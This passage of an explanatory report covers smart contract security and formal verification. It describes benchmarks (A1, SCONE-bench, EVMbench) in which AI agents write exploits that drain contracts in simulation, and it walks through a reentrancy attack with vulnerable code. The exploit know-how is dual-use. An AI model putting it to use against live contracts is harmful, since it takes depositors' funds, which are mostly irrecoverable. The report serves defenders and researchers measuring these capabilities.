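# Formal verification of smart contracts against automated exploitation

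## How smart contracts hold money and what it means to verify one

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and runs when a transaction calls it. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, so no bank or company has to vouch for the balances. Ethereum, which Vitalik Buterin proposed in a 2014 white paper, was designed mainly to run such programs, and people now use them to trade, lend and borrow. A set of contracts that offers such a service is called a decentralized finance (DeFi) protocol.

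Smart contracts have bugs, like all software, but a bug in a contract can let whoever finds it take the contract's money. *Formal Specification, Verification, and Synthesis* (Tripakis, 2026) lists, among other cases, the theft of about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO in 2016 and about $200 million from the exchange Cetus in 2025. AI agents can now find and exploit some of these bugs on their own. One defence is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. How well this protects a contract depends on what the statement covers and whether the proof applies to the code that actually runs.

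### Accounts, transactions and code

Ethereum has two kinds of account, and both can hold ether, the network's own currency. A person controls a user account with a private key, a secret number that produces the signatures the network accepts. A contract account has no private key. It consists of code, stored data and a balance, all at one address. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation, the contract's code controls the account, and nobody can change that code after deployment. Developers who want to allow upgrades use a proxy, a contract that forwards its calls to code they can replace.

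A transaction is a signed instruction from a user account. It specifies a contract, one of the contract's functions and the inputs to that function, and it can carry ether. A contract never starts by itself, but once a transaction calls it, it can call other contracts, which can call others in turn. Developers call this composability, and it lets anyone build a new service out of contracts that strangers wrote, without asking permission.

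Each step of the computation uses gas, a unit of work for which the sender pays a fee in ether. The sender sets a gas limit beforehand. If the gas runs out or a condition in the code fails, the transaction reverts, meaning the network undoes all its changes but keeps the fee. Transactions are therefore atomic, so either all their steps take effect or none do. This protects ordinary users from half-finished payments. It also limits an attacker's losses, since the attacker can write the theft as a contract whose last line reverts the transaction if there is no profit. A failed attempt then costs only the fee. Tripakis calculates that the fee for a simple transfer was about ten cents at September 2025 prices. An elaborate attack uses more gas.

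A token is an entry in a table inside a contract, with addresses in one column and amounts in the other. Sending a token means calling a function that subtracts from the sender's row and adds to the recipient's. Most tokens on Ethereum follow a standard called ERC-20, a common set of functions that lets any contract handle these tokens in the same way.

Developers usually write contracts in a language called Solidity. A compiler translates this source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) executes. Only the bytecode goes onto the blockchain, so a bug in the compiler can put a flaw into a contract whose source code is sound.

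### A deposit and a withdrawal

Wrapped Ether, or WETH, is a widely used contract that takes in ether and issues the same amount of a token that follows the ERC-20 standard, which ether does not. Its two core functions are `deposit` and `withdraw`. The `deposit` function increases the caller's row by the amount of ether sent with the call. The `withdraw` function checks that the caller's row covers the requested amount, subtracts that amount, and then sends the ether. Suppose Ben has already deposited 5 ether when Alice arrives.

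| Call | Alice's row | Ben's row | Ether in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Alice's first call | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Alice deposits 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Alice withdraws 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Alice asks for 2 more; the call reverts | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The code made the payment in the third line and rejected the one in the fourth, with no person deciding either. If the programmer had forgotten the subtraction, Alice could have withdrawn 3 ether after her deposit, then 3 again, then the last 2, and 5 of those 8 ether would have been Ben's. The payments would still have been accepted by every computer on the network, which checks only that the signatures are valid and that the bytecode ran by the rules of the EVM, because the ledger has no record of what the programmer intended.

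Ben is unlikely to get his ether back, since stolen assets are "mostly irrecoverable" according to *Smart contract security*. A block counts as irreversible after about 12.8 minutes, according to Cyfrin's *The lifecycle of a transaction*. Changing it after that would take an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars, according to *Transactions*. Some thieves return money in exchange for a reward, and the companies behind some tokens can freeze them, but both depend on someone outside the contract choosing to help.

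### Exchanges, lending and oracles

Attackers most often target two services. One is the automated exchange, where people trade against a pool of two tokens instead of against each other. Depositors supply the tokens and earn fees. In the simplest design, the pool holds x of one token and y of the other, and the contract accepts any trade that keeps x × y equal to a fixed value k. If a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, k is 20,000,000 and one ether costs 2,000 dollars. If a trader then pays in 10 ether, the pool has 110 ether and must keep 20,000,000 / 110, or about 181,818 dollar tokens. Ignoring fees, the trader receives the remaining 18,182, or about 1,818 dollars per ether, and the pool's price falls to about 1,653 dollars. Large trades move the price a lot. The depositors' money is safe only if no sequence of trades can reduce k.

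The other is collateralized lending. The contract has no way to identify or sue its borrowers, so it lends only against collateral worth more than the loan. In a protocol that lends up to 75% of the collateral's value, a borrower who deposits 10 ether at 2,000 dollars each can borrow 15,000 dollar-pegged tokens, which other users have supplied to earn interest. If ether falls to 1,900 dollars, the limit drops to 14,250 and the loan exceeds it. Anyone may then repay the debt and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. If the price drops below 1,500 dollars before anyone does this, the collateral no longer covers the loan and the lenders bear the loss.

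For all of this, the contract needs the price of ether, but it cannot look up anything outside the blockchain. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, this is by design, because relying on outside information could endanger the agreement among the network's computers. An oracle is a mechanism that supplies a contract with outside data, usually prices. A lending protocol can also read the price from an exchange pool on the same blockchain, which is convenient but can be dangerous. Somebody who pays 200,000 dollar tokens into the pool above takes out 50 ether and leaves 400,000 tokens against 50 ether, a price of 8,000. A lender that relied on this price would lend four times as much as it should against each ether. The trade and the loan fit into one atomic transaction, so nobody can correct the price between them. The attacker doesn't need to own the 200,000 tokens, since a flash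 loan provides them without collateral if they are repaid within the same transaction. Both contracts would have worked as written. The flaw is in how they combine, so a check of either one alone could easily miss it.

### Why attackers can rehearse

Someone who means to rob a smart contract can practise on a copy of it, because the blockchain must publish every contract's bytecode, stored data and balance for the network to function. Even data that a programmer has marked "private" is open to any reader; the marking only keeps other contracts from reading it directly (Consensys, *The smart contract security mindset*). The EVM is also deterministic, so every computer that starts from the same state and runs the same sequence of transactions arrives at the same result (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*).

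An attacker can therefore copy the whole chain's state at a chosen block, run the copy on a private machine, and try transactions until one makes a profit. Nothing reaches the public network until the attacker sends the finished version. Researchers measuring AI agents' skill use the same method. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, gave each agent a local copy of a blockchain, the source code of a target contract and some play money. They counted an exploit as a success only if it raised the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units of the chain's own currency. Peng and colleagues made some of their copies from one block before a real theft. The money an exploit takes on such a copy is its simulated revenue.

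An attacker's rehearsal on a copy of the blockchain is exact only for the block at which the copy was made. By the time the real transaction runs, other people's trades may have moved a price or emptied a pool. The attacker still risks little more than the transaction fee, because a transaction that fails is reversed in full. Defenders can test on the same copies, and before deployment only they have the code.

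### Specification, invariant, audit, fuzzing and proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a contract must do or must never do. An invariant is a property that must hold in every state the contract can reach. An obvious invariant for the deposit contract is that the sum of all rows, which is the total it owes, never exceeds its ether balance. The version without the subtraction breaks this invariant as soon as Alice withdraws her first 3 ether, because the rows still add up to 8 ether while the contract holds only 5.

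An audit is a time-limited review in which outside experts read the code and often run tools on it. Auditors would almost certainly notice a missing subtraction in a contract of this size, but they might overlook one in a protocol of many thousands of lines. Their report lists only what they found in the weeks they had.

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find one that breaks a stated property. Here, a fuzzer would make random deposits and withdrawals for random users and compare the two totals after each call. It would catch the missing subtraction within a few calls. But an amount in the EVM can take 2²⁵⁶ values, and the fuzzer would probably miss an error that occurs at only one of them.

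A formal proof covers all of them. For this contract, the proof starts at deployment, when the sum of the rows and the balance are both zero. A deposit of d adds d to both, and a withdrawal of w subtracts w from both. So if the sum of the rows did not exceed the balance before a call, it does not exceed it afterwards, and the same holds for any number of calls in any order. Formally verifying the contract means having a machine check every step of such an argument.

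The argument holds only if it covers every way the totals can change, and people overlook some. In *Formally Verifying the World's Most Popular Smart Contract*, Tong tried to prove a stricter invariant for WETH, that the rows always add up to exactly the balance. The proof tool found a counterexample in which another contract destroys itself and forces its remaining ether onto WETH's address without calling `deposit`. This raises the balance without changing any row. It harms nobody, since the contract then holds more than it owes, and Tong did prove the weaker invariant.

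Tong had rewritten WETH's behaviour by hand as a set of equations, and the proof covers only those equations, so a mistake in the rewriting could have hidden a real bug. *evm-smith*, by a developer who goes by the name leonardoalt, avoids this problem for a stripped-down WETH of 86 bytes by proving the invariant for the bytecode itself, even against malicious contracts that call back in the middle of a withdrawal. The AI model Claude wrote both the bytecode and the proof, and leonardoalt read the bytecode and the statement of the theorem. The result still relies on the program that checks the proof, the mathematical model of the EVM, and a short list of assumptions, one of which is that these 86 bytes are the ones at the contract's address. The theorem shows that no successful transaction leaves the contract owing more than it has, but not that a withdrawal will succeed. Tong needed a separate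 proof to show that depositors can always get their ether out.

The choice of property matters more than any of this. If the contract had a third function, `transfer`, which moves an amount from one row to another, and the programmer forgot to check who is calling it, Carol could move Ben's 5 ether to her own row and withdraw them. The contract would never owe more than it holds during this theft, so a proof of the invariant would be correct but would not protect Ben. To rule out the theft, someone has to think of and write down another property, that only a row's owner or a person the owner has authorised can reduce its balance.

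### Two meanings of "verified"

Blockchain explorers, the websites on which people look up contracts and transactions, label many contracts "Verified". *Verifying smart contracts* describes the procedure behind the label. A developer submits source code and compiler settings, and the explorer recompiles the source and compares the result with the bytecode at the contract's address. If they match, the explorer publishes the source and applies the label, which doesn't mean that anything has been proved about the contract. The published source can also mislead readers, because the compiled instructions don't contain comments or variable names, so a dishonest developer can submit a version with misleading ones. "Published source" would be a better name for the label, and "formally verified" is best kept for contracts that a machine has proved to satisfy a stated specification.

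*What is source code verification?*, from Sourcify, a service that does this matching, warns that a verified contract's source may still be malicious or full of bugs. Xiao and colleagues studied recent tokens on Binance Smart Chain, a network that also runs the EVM. Of the 39,000 that had changed hands in September 2025, 23,500 were labeled verified. Their AI agents examined the 2,849 of these with at least $1,000 available for trading and found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in two. If anything, the label helps an attacker, who gets readable source code instead of bytecode. By contrast, the small contract in leonardoalt's experiment has a machine-checked proof but no Solidity source for an explorer to compile.

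## Automated attackers, from frontrunning bots to AI agents

Programs have been taking money from users of smart contracts since at least 2017. The early ones were frontrunning bots, which watch pending transactions and get their own executed first for profit. Unlike these bots, AI agents look for flaws in the contracts themselves. Within about a year, the best agents in simulated tests went from exploiting almost none of their targets to exploiting most of them.

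### Profiting from pending transactions

After a sender signs a transaction, their computer passes it to others on the network. It waits in the mempool, the set of pending transactions, and takes effect only when someone puts it into a block. Until then, anyone who runs a computer on the network can read it and simulate its effects. In 2018, miners assembled the blocks (validators do so now) and usually put the transactions with the highest gas price first. A bot that spotted a profitable transaction could get ahead of it by sending a similar one at a higher gas price.

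Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded these contests for nine months for *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). In one of them, on November 15, 2018, somebody had offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ether, sell them to the buyer for 0.93 ether, and keep 0.79 ether, then about $267. Both trades fitted into one atomic transaction, so the bot's owner could not get stuck with the tokens. Two bots competed for the profit, each sending more than forty bids in under 14 seconds. The winner paid more than five times its opening gas price, a fee of only about $5. The loser's transaction failed in the same block and cost a smaller fee.

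The exchange had worked as its programmers intended, so no proof about its code would have saved the buyer.

Daian and colleagues introduced the term miner extractable value for the money that miners can make from contracts, for example by choosing the order of transactions in a block. The usual term is now maximal extractable value (MEV), because others collect it too. They counted more than $6 million from one narrow kind of MEV, trades like the one above that make a profit in every token involved, on only some of the exchanges. They also warned that MEV could endanger the blockchain itself. If an old block contains enough of it, miners may earn more by rewriting that block than by adding new ones.

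Reordering transactions does not break an invariant like the one proved for WETH. But a trader can get a very bad price from an exchange pool if somebody else trades just before them, even when the pool breaks no invariant.

### Copying an exploit without understanding it

Most frontrunning bots look for particular kinds of trade. Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2021) describes the generalized frontrunner, which checks every pending transaction. It copies the transaction, replaces the sender's address with its owner's, and sends the copy if that would make a profit. It can also run the transaction privately and copy just one profitable call from inside it. The bot can do all this without any information about the transaction's purpose.

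An employee of Paradigm, an investment firm, learned how well this works while trying to rescue someone's money. A user of the exchange Uniswap had accidentally sent about $12,000 worth of pool shares to the pool's own address. Uniswap's `burn` function redeems any shares held at that address and pays the proceeds to any address the caller chooses. It is designed this way because depositors normally send their shares and call `burn` in the same transaction. This user had only sent the shares, so anyone could call `burn` and take the money.

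The rescuers expected bots to copy a plain call to `burn`, so they hid the call inside a contract of their own. One transaction would activate the contract and a second would collect the money, so the second would fail if a bot tried it alone. Both transactions had to be in the same block, but the second ended up in a later one, and someone else took the money within seconds of that transaction reaching the mempool.

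*The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) shows why hiding the call gives so little protection. The paper reports that, on past blockchain data, a program that copied transactions and only swapped the addresses would have earned thousands of dollars a month until traders moved their logic into contracts that reject calls from unauthorised addresses. It presents a tool called APE that gets around this defence by identifying which of the victim's contracts block the copy and generating substitutes for them.

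But the $12,000 had been available to everyone for about eight hours before the rescue, and no bot had taken it. A copying bot can take money only after somebody else has worked out how. It also has to see the transaction in time, and a sender who knows a miner can bypass the mempool by having the transaction put directly into a block. Copying therefore adds to the danger only after someone has found a flaw, as in the 2022 theft from the Nomad bridge, where people copied the first exploit by hand.

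### Agents that write their own exploits

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes a system called A1 that starts from a contract's address instead of somebody else's transaction. A1 gives a language model tools for fetching the contract's published source, reading its stored data and running code on a copy of the blockchain. The model writes an exploit and A1 runs it. If the exploit makes no profit, the model gets the error messages and tries again, for up to five attempts in total. Language models often report flaws that don't exist, and requiring a profitable exploit filters out such reports.

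One of the targets was sgETH, a token that holders could redeem for ether. Its programmers had let anyone call the function that transfers ownership. On the first attempt, A1 tried to give itself the right to create tokens, but the contract rejected the call. On the second, it took ownership first but found no exchange on which to sell the new tokens. On the third, it redeemed them with the protocol and made 2.36 ether. The contract lacked the property that only the current owner can appoint a new one, which is easy to state and for a prover to check. Gervais and Zhou argue that a fuzzer could have had difficulty finding this attack because it needs two cooperating addresses, while the language models identified this requirement easily.

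Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 real thefts from April 2021 to April 2025, with six models and two runs for each. Together, the models reproduced 26 of the thefts. The best, OpenAI's o3-pro, reproduced 23. Twenty-seven of the thefts came from a collection called VERITE. A1 reproduced 17 of these (63%), compared with 10 for ItyFuzz, an established fuzzer. The fuzzer that VERITE is named after exploits all 27, because the collection contains only its successes.

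A1 did best on missing access checks and general logic errors. It was much weaker on tokens with unusual rules, such as a fee on every transfer, where an exploit may depend on the exact order and size of many trades. Some of the ten thefts that no model could reproduce needed several transactions spread over time, which the test did not allow. Speed was rarely an obstacle. A run with o3-pro, the slowest model, took 34 minutes on average. In half of the thefts that Gervais and Zhou could date, the flaw had been open for more than 24 days before the thief used it.

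Of A1's $9.33 million in simulated revenue, $8.59 million came from one contract, Uranium, an exchange that was robbed in 2021. The models may have remembered this theft. When Gervais and Zhou deleted all the functions from eight contracts and asked the models for the flaws again, three models still named Uranium's with confidence, including both that had exploited it. The five thefts that took place after the training data of o3 and o3-pro ended are better evidence of skill. A1 reproduced all five, earning about $120,000 in simulated revenue.

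### SCONE-bench

Xiao and colleagues also built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible networks. Each agent had eight one-hour attempts per contract. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated revenue.

Since many of these thefts had been written about before the models' training ended, Xiao and colleagues also counted the later ones separately. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. Models from a year earlier had exploited 2%. The money was again concentrated in a few contracts, with two of the 19 accounting for 92% of it. The size of a loss depends mainly on how much the contract holds, and Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between loss size and code complexity. The attacker's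 thoroughness also matters. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one flawed token, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by draining every pool in which people traded it.

In all these tests, the agent worked on a contract that somebody had already exploited. The scan of recent tokens covered contracts with no known flaws. The two flaws that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found were worth $3,694 in simulation, only slightly more than the cost of GPT-5's scan.

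The first flaw was in a token that pays its holders a share of every trade. Its developers forgot to mark the function that calculates a holder's reward as `view`, the keyword that stops a function from changing stored data. As a result, every call credited the caller with extra tokens. This violated the property that calling the function leaves all balances unchanged. The second flaw was in a service for launching new tokens, which sets aside part of the trading fees for a beneficiary chosen by the token's creator. If the creator had not chosen one, any caller could name an address and withdraw the fees. This violated the property that only a beneficiary appointed by the creator can be paid. Each property can be written in one line, and a developer who had tried to prove them would have found the flaws.

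People also found both flaws. A volunteer rescued the money from the first contract while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging their own rescue. Four days after the agents discovered the second flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. Two finds in 2,849 contracts is a low rate, but it is weak evidence of the agents' skill because nobody knows how many of the other contracts are flawed.

### The May 2026 results and Truebit's share

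Anthropic repeated the benchmark with newer models and 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026, by which time every tested model's training data had ended (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users, exploited all 12 and made $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the simulated exploit revenue of Anthropic's best models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

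One of the 12 contracts belonged to Truebit, a protocol that lost about $26 million in January 2026, according to DL News. Cheng and colleagues give no figures for single contracts, but if Mythos Preview took as much as the real thief did, Truebit accounts for roughly three-quarters of its $35 million. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model that could exploit Truebit, so the remaining models' totals include no money from that contract. Much of the jump in revenue may therefore depend on whether a model could exploit this one contract, and a doubling time calculated from such totals does not reliably predict future revenue.

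The count of contracts is firmer evidence than the money, because a single rich target can't distort it, but the sample is small. A model that succeeds on 80% of such contracts would succeed on all 12 about one time in fifteen. The results also date from May, and companies have released stronger models since.

### EVMbench and its critics

A developer has to find every flaw and repair it without breaking anything else, while a thief needs only one working exploit. EVMbench tests AI agents at both defense and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws taken from 40 audits, most of them public auditing competitions. Other accounts of the benchmark give 120 flaws. In detect mode, an agent reads the code and reports its flaws. In patch mode, it has to remove the flaw while keeping the contract's normal functions working. In exploit mode, it has to drain the contract's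 funds on a private blockchain.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% in exploit mode, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier. The best detect score was 45.6%. OpenAI attributes the difference between modes to exploit mode giving agents a clear goal to keep working towards, whereas in detect mode they sometimes stop after finding one flaw. When told which mechanism was broken, GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws, and similar hints raised its exploit score from 62.5% to 76.4%. The benchmark's paper concludes that discovering a flaw is harder than exploiting or repairing it.

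In *Beyond Detection*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told agents the type and location of each flaw in advance, and the agents produced working exploits for 94% of 104 test contracts. These contracts come from a standard collection of textbook flaws, and most real targets are harder to exploit.

OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits contracts and maintains a widely used library of contract code, checked part of EVMbench and concluded that at least four entries labelled as severe flaws are not flaws. One entry describes cancelling the same order twice to collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the name of the order's owner, and the contract rejects any cancellation of an order without an owner. Another depends on a subtraction that goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number, but the contract uses a newer version of Solidity, which stops the transaction when that happens.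 In detect mode, an agent that correctly dismissed these attacks would have lost points.

Four entries out of about 120 are too few to change the overall results, although OpenZeppelin reviewed only a subset and there may be more. They show how hard it is to determine by reading whether an attack works. Running an exploit can show that a flaw is real, but showing that it is not requires a proof that the attack is impossible, for instance that a second cancellation always fails.

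OpenZeppelin also objects that most of the audits were public before the models' training ended, so a model may have read the answers. Peng and colleagues tested this by collecting 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, when all the models in their study were already on sale. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. Nearly all the agents found the flaw in six of the 22 cases, mostly where it lay in a single function. All of them missed it in four others, which typically involved several contracts or assumptions about another protocol.

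Peng and colleagues asked five agents to exploit the same 22 contracts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. They took this as directly contradicting the claim that discovery is the hard part. The result also seems to contradict those from SCONE-bench, where an older Claude model did well on thefts it could not have read about, though the two tests differed in several ways.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
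|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20 contracts robbed after June 1, 2025 | 22 contracts robbed after mid-February 2026 |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 and four others |
| Attempts per contract and model | 8 | 1 |
| Time limit per attempt | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Funds for the attack | A million units of the chain's currency | The agent had to prepare the tokens itself |
| Contracts exploited | 13 | 0 |

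The difference in funds probably explains a good part of the gap. Peng and colleagues report that their agents often failed to assemble the necessary sequence of flash loans, token approvals and other calls. An agent with a million ether doesn't need a flash loan, and A1's agents also had ample simulated funds. Real thieves lack such funds, so the stricter test is closer to an actual theft in this respect, but borrowing the money is a routine step that an attacker could prepare once and reuse. The score of zero is therefore better evidence about this set-up than about the models' abilities. Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 12 out of 12, again with several attempts per contract.

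Peng and colleagues' other findings hold up better. The ranking of models changed with the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools ranked second on the audit flaws but last on the real thefts. Changing the software that connects a model to its tools shifted detection scores by up to five percentage points. Neither EVMbench nor their own test penalizes false alarms, so an agent can raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. No agent detected a flaw in which a contract rounded an amount in the wrong direction, the kind of error that let attackers steal more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer in 2025.

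All these benchmarks consist of flaws that auditors or thieves had already found, so they can't measure how often an agent would find one that everyone else has missed. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a contract is safe, since the best agent in Peng and colleagues' test missed seven of 20 real flaws.

### Signs of AI in real thefts

A blockchain doesn't record who or what wrote a transaction, so the evidence that thieves use AI is indirect. Most of it comes from companies that sell protection against theft. Stephen Ajayi of the security firm Hacken told DL News that attackers now probe thousands of contracts within minutes and try identical exploits on many of them at once. Ajayi said this was consistent with AI, but also with ordinary scripts. Frontrunning bots were working at such speeds years before language models could write an exploit.

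Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* counts 33 thefts from outdated contracts and tokens on BNB Chain (formerly Binance Smart Chain) in the first half of 2026, and attributes the pattern to attackers who scan old code with AI tools. Each theft took between $10,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars. These amounts are roughly what one would expect if searching for flaws had become cheap enough to make small targets worthwhile, but they don't show that AI was the reason. The thefts also made up a small part of total losses, since the ten largest incidents of the half-year accounted for 84%.

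Attackers stole at least $36.7 million in six months from protocols with contracts whose source code was never published, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Without the source, an attacker has to work from the bytecode or from a rough reconstruction of the source produced by a program called a decompiler. This used to take an expert a long time. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, argues that language models can now analyze thousands of decompiled contracts and rank them by how much money they would yield.

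The argument is plausible, and Cantina, another security company, makes the same argument in *the truebit exploit explained*. The experiments only partly support it. A1 can't work without published source code, and Xiao and colleagues excluded contracts without it from their scan of new tokens. The total is also a poor measure of how common such thefts are. If Chainalysis counted Truebit, that one theft accounts for about 70% of the $36.7 million.

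Truebit is the most frequently mentioned case. One expert told DL News that it was a likely candidate for an AI-assisted theft, though nobody has confirmed this. Rekt's account of the theft, *Truebit*, suggests that the thief was experienced. The same wallet had drained another protocol, Sparkle, 12 days earlier, and investigators traced the wallet's funding back to November. A specialist in old contracts would leave these traces whether or not they used AI.

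Of the Anthropic models that Cheng and colleagues tested, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could exploit Truebit within eight attempts, and Anthropic released both after the theft. So the thief probably did not rely on a Claude model working alone. Another company's model might have been able to carry out the exploit, or a skilled person could have used a weaker model for part of the work.

The flaw was in how Truebit's roughly five-year-old contract calculated prices. For a contract that trades its own token, the property to prove is that nobody can buy tokens from it and immediately sell them back for more than they paid. Truebit's contracts were upgradeable, so its developers could have repaired the flaw at any time in those five years if they had found it.

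## The DAO theft of 2016 and the first contract verifiers

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund without managers, made up of contracts on Ethereum. People who bought its tokens could vote on which projects to finance. Between April 30 and May 28, 2016, it sold about 1.15 billion tokens for some 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. By late May, flaws in the code had become a concern, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*, which reports the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On June 17 an attacker began moving ether out of the fund and soon had 3.6 million, about a third of the total. Luu, Chu and colleagues put the loss at $60 million in *Making Smart Contracts Smarter*.

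The attacker used reentrancy, which means calling back into a contract before an earlier call has finished updating the contract's records. In *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts*, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call the theft a variant of a well-documented attack. Abraham, Golan-Gueta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts* that an audit of an unrelated contract had found nearly the same mistake shortly before the theft.

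### How reentrancy works

The contract below keeps a row for each depositor, as WETH does, but it pays before it updates the row.

```
1  mapping(address => uint) credit;
2  function deposit() public payable { credit[msg.sender] += msg.value; }
3  function withdrawAll() public {
4    uint amount = credit[msg.sender];
5    require(amount > 0);
6    (bool paid, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
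7    require(paid);
8    credit[msg.sender] = 0;
9  }
```

Line 6 sends the ether to the caller. If the caller is a contract, the payment also runs that contract's code, and `withdrawAll` waits at line 6 until the code has finished. Suppose Carol's contract has deposited 100 ether and other people have deposited 300. She has written it to call `withdrawAll` again each time it receives ether, and to stop after the fourth payment because a fifth would fail.

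| Step | Carol's row | Ether in the fund | Ether paid to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| First call pays | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Second call, inside the first, pays | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Third call, inside the second, pays | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Fourth call, inside the third, pays | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| All four calls reach line 8 and finish | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Every nested call passes the check in line 5, because no call has reached line 8 yet. At the end, the fund is empty, but the other depositors' rows still add up to 300. This breaks the invariant proved for WETH, that the rows never add up to more than the balance. In that proof, a withdrawal was a single step, but here the attacker's code runs between the payment and the update of the row.

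Bhargavan and colleagues describe a worse version, in which the function subtracts the amount after paying instead of setting the row to zero. In the Solidity of 2016, two nested withdrawals of 100 would subtract 200 from a row holding 100. The row would wrap around to a huge number, and the attacker could then withdraw everything left in the contract without further nesting.

### Two repairs

One repair is to move line 8 before the payment. The first call then sets Carol's row to zero and pays her 100 ether. The nested call reads zero and reverts at line 5. The fund keeps 300 ether, which is what it owes the others. If the payment fails, line 7 reverts the call and restores Carol's row, so an honest depositor loses nothing by the row being updated first.

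The other repair is a lock. The contract stores a value, `locked`, and `withdrawAll` begins by checking that it is false and setting it to true. The last line sets it back to false. A nested call made before then fails the check and reverts.

A lock must cover every function that uses the rows. Suppose the fund also has a `transfer` function, and the programmer has put the lock only on `withdrawAll`. When Carol's contract receives its 100 ether, its row still shows 100, and it can transfer that balance to a second address. Line 8 then sets an empty row to zero, and the second address withdraws another 100. Updating the row before sending the ether prevents this too, since the row is already empty when Carol's code runs. A lock also depends on the compiler. Card and Marmsoler mention in *Isabelle/EVM* that in 2023 a bug in the compiler for Vyper, another contract language, produced bytecode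 whose locks failed although the source was correct.

### Reversing the theft

Nobody could change The DAO's code to fix the flaw, but its rules gave the community some time. A holder who wanted to leave had to split off a new contract, a "child DAO" with a copy of the original code, and the stolen ether went into one of these. From June 21, a group of rescuers used the same flaw to drain about 8.1 million ether into their own child DAOs, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*. The thief and the rescuers could then have followed each other from split to split indefinitely, and BitMEX notes that a script could have done this easily.

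On June 24 Ethereum's developers proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules, that would have blocked the thief's transactions. On July 20 most of the network instead adopted a hard fork, a change of rules that computers running the old software reject. The new rules moved the ether to an account from which the fund's investors could claim it at a rate of 1 ether per 100 tokens (AI Incident Database).

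Opponents objected that this violated the basic principles of a blockchain. Supporters of smart contracts had promised that "code is law", meaning that a contract's terms are whatever its code does and no authority can overrule the result. The thief had only called functions that anybody could call. If a majority can cancel the outcome of one contract, users of every other contract depend on the majority's goodwill. Some opponents kept running the old rules, and their version of the ledger, in which the theft stands, still exists as Ethereum Classic.

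Few victims can hope for a fork to recover their money. The people who run the network's computers have to agree to install new software, and in this case many of them had a reason to. The theft affected 17% of all ether, according to Hirai (2017), in *Specifying the Ethereum Virtual Machine for Theorem Provers*. The ether was also still in child DAOs a month later, so the fork could move it without affecting anyone else's transactions. Once a thief has sold stolen assets through exchange pools, they are mixed with other people's money, and reversing the theft would mean taking assets from people who traded in good faith.

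### Searching for the pattern in bytecode

Luu and colleagues responded with Oyente, a tool that finds four kinds of flaw by symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values. Oyente works on bytecode, so it doesn't need the source code. It collects the conditions under which a real execution would take each path through the code, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to discard paths whose conditions contradict each other.

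Oyente looks for reentrancy by checking, at each call to another contract, whether the conditions for reaching that call still hold with the values stored at that moment. In the fund above, execution reaches line 6 only if the caller's row is greater than zero. The row is still 100 at line 6, so a second call could also reach it, and the function is vulnerable. After the first repair, the row is zero by that point and the condition fails.

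Luu and colleagues ran Oyente on 19,366 contracts, which together held about 3 million ether, and it flagged 8,833 of them. Most of the warnings were about something other than reentrancy:

| Flaw | Contracts flagged |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the failure of a call to another contract | 5,411 |
| A result that depends on the order of transactions | 3,056 |
| Reentrancy | 340 |
| Payments that depend on a block's timestamp | 83 |

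Many contracts were copies of each other, and only 1,682 of the flagged ones were distinct. Luu and colleagues could get source code for 175 of these and found ten false alarms. This low rate is weak evidence of how accurately Oyente detects reentrancy, because source code was available for only two of the contracts flagged for it. One was The DAO. The other contained the reentrancy pattern but nobody could exploit it, because it paid with the `send` instruction, which gives the recipient too little gas to call back. Abraham and colleagues later gave Oyente several repaired versions of a small DAO-like contract, and it reported reentrancy in all of them.

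Oyente can also miss flaws. It reached its 30-minute limit per contract 267 times, and it detects only the patterns programmed into it.

### Translating contracts for a proof checker

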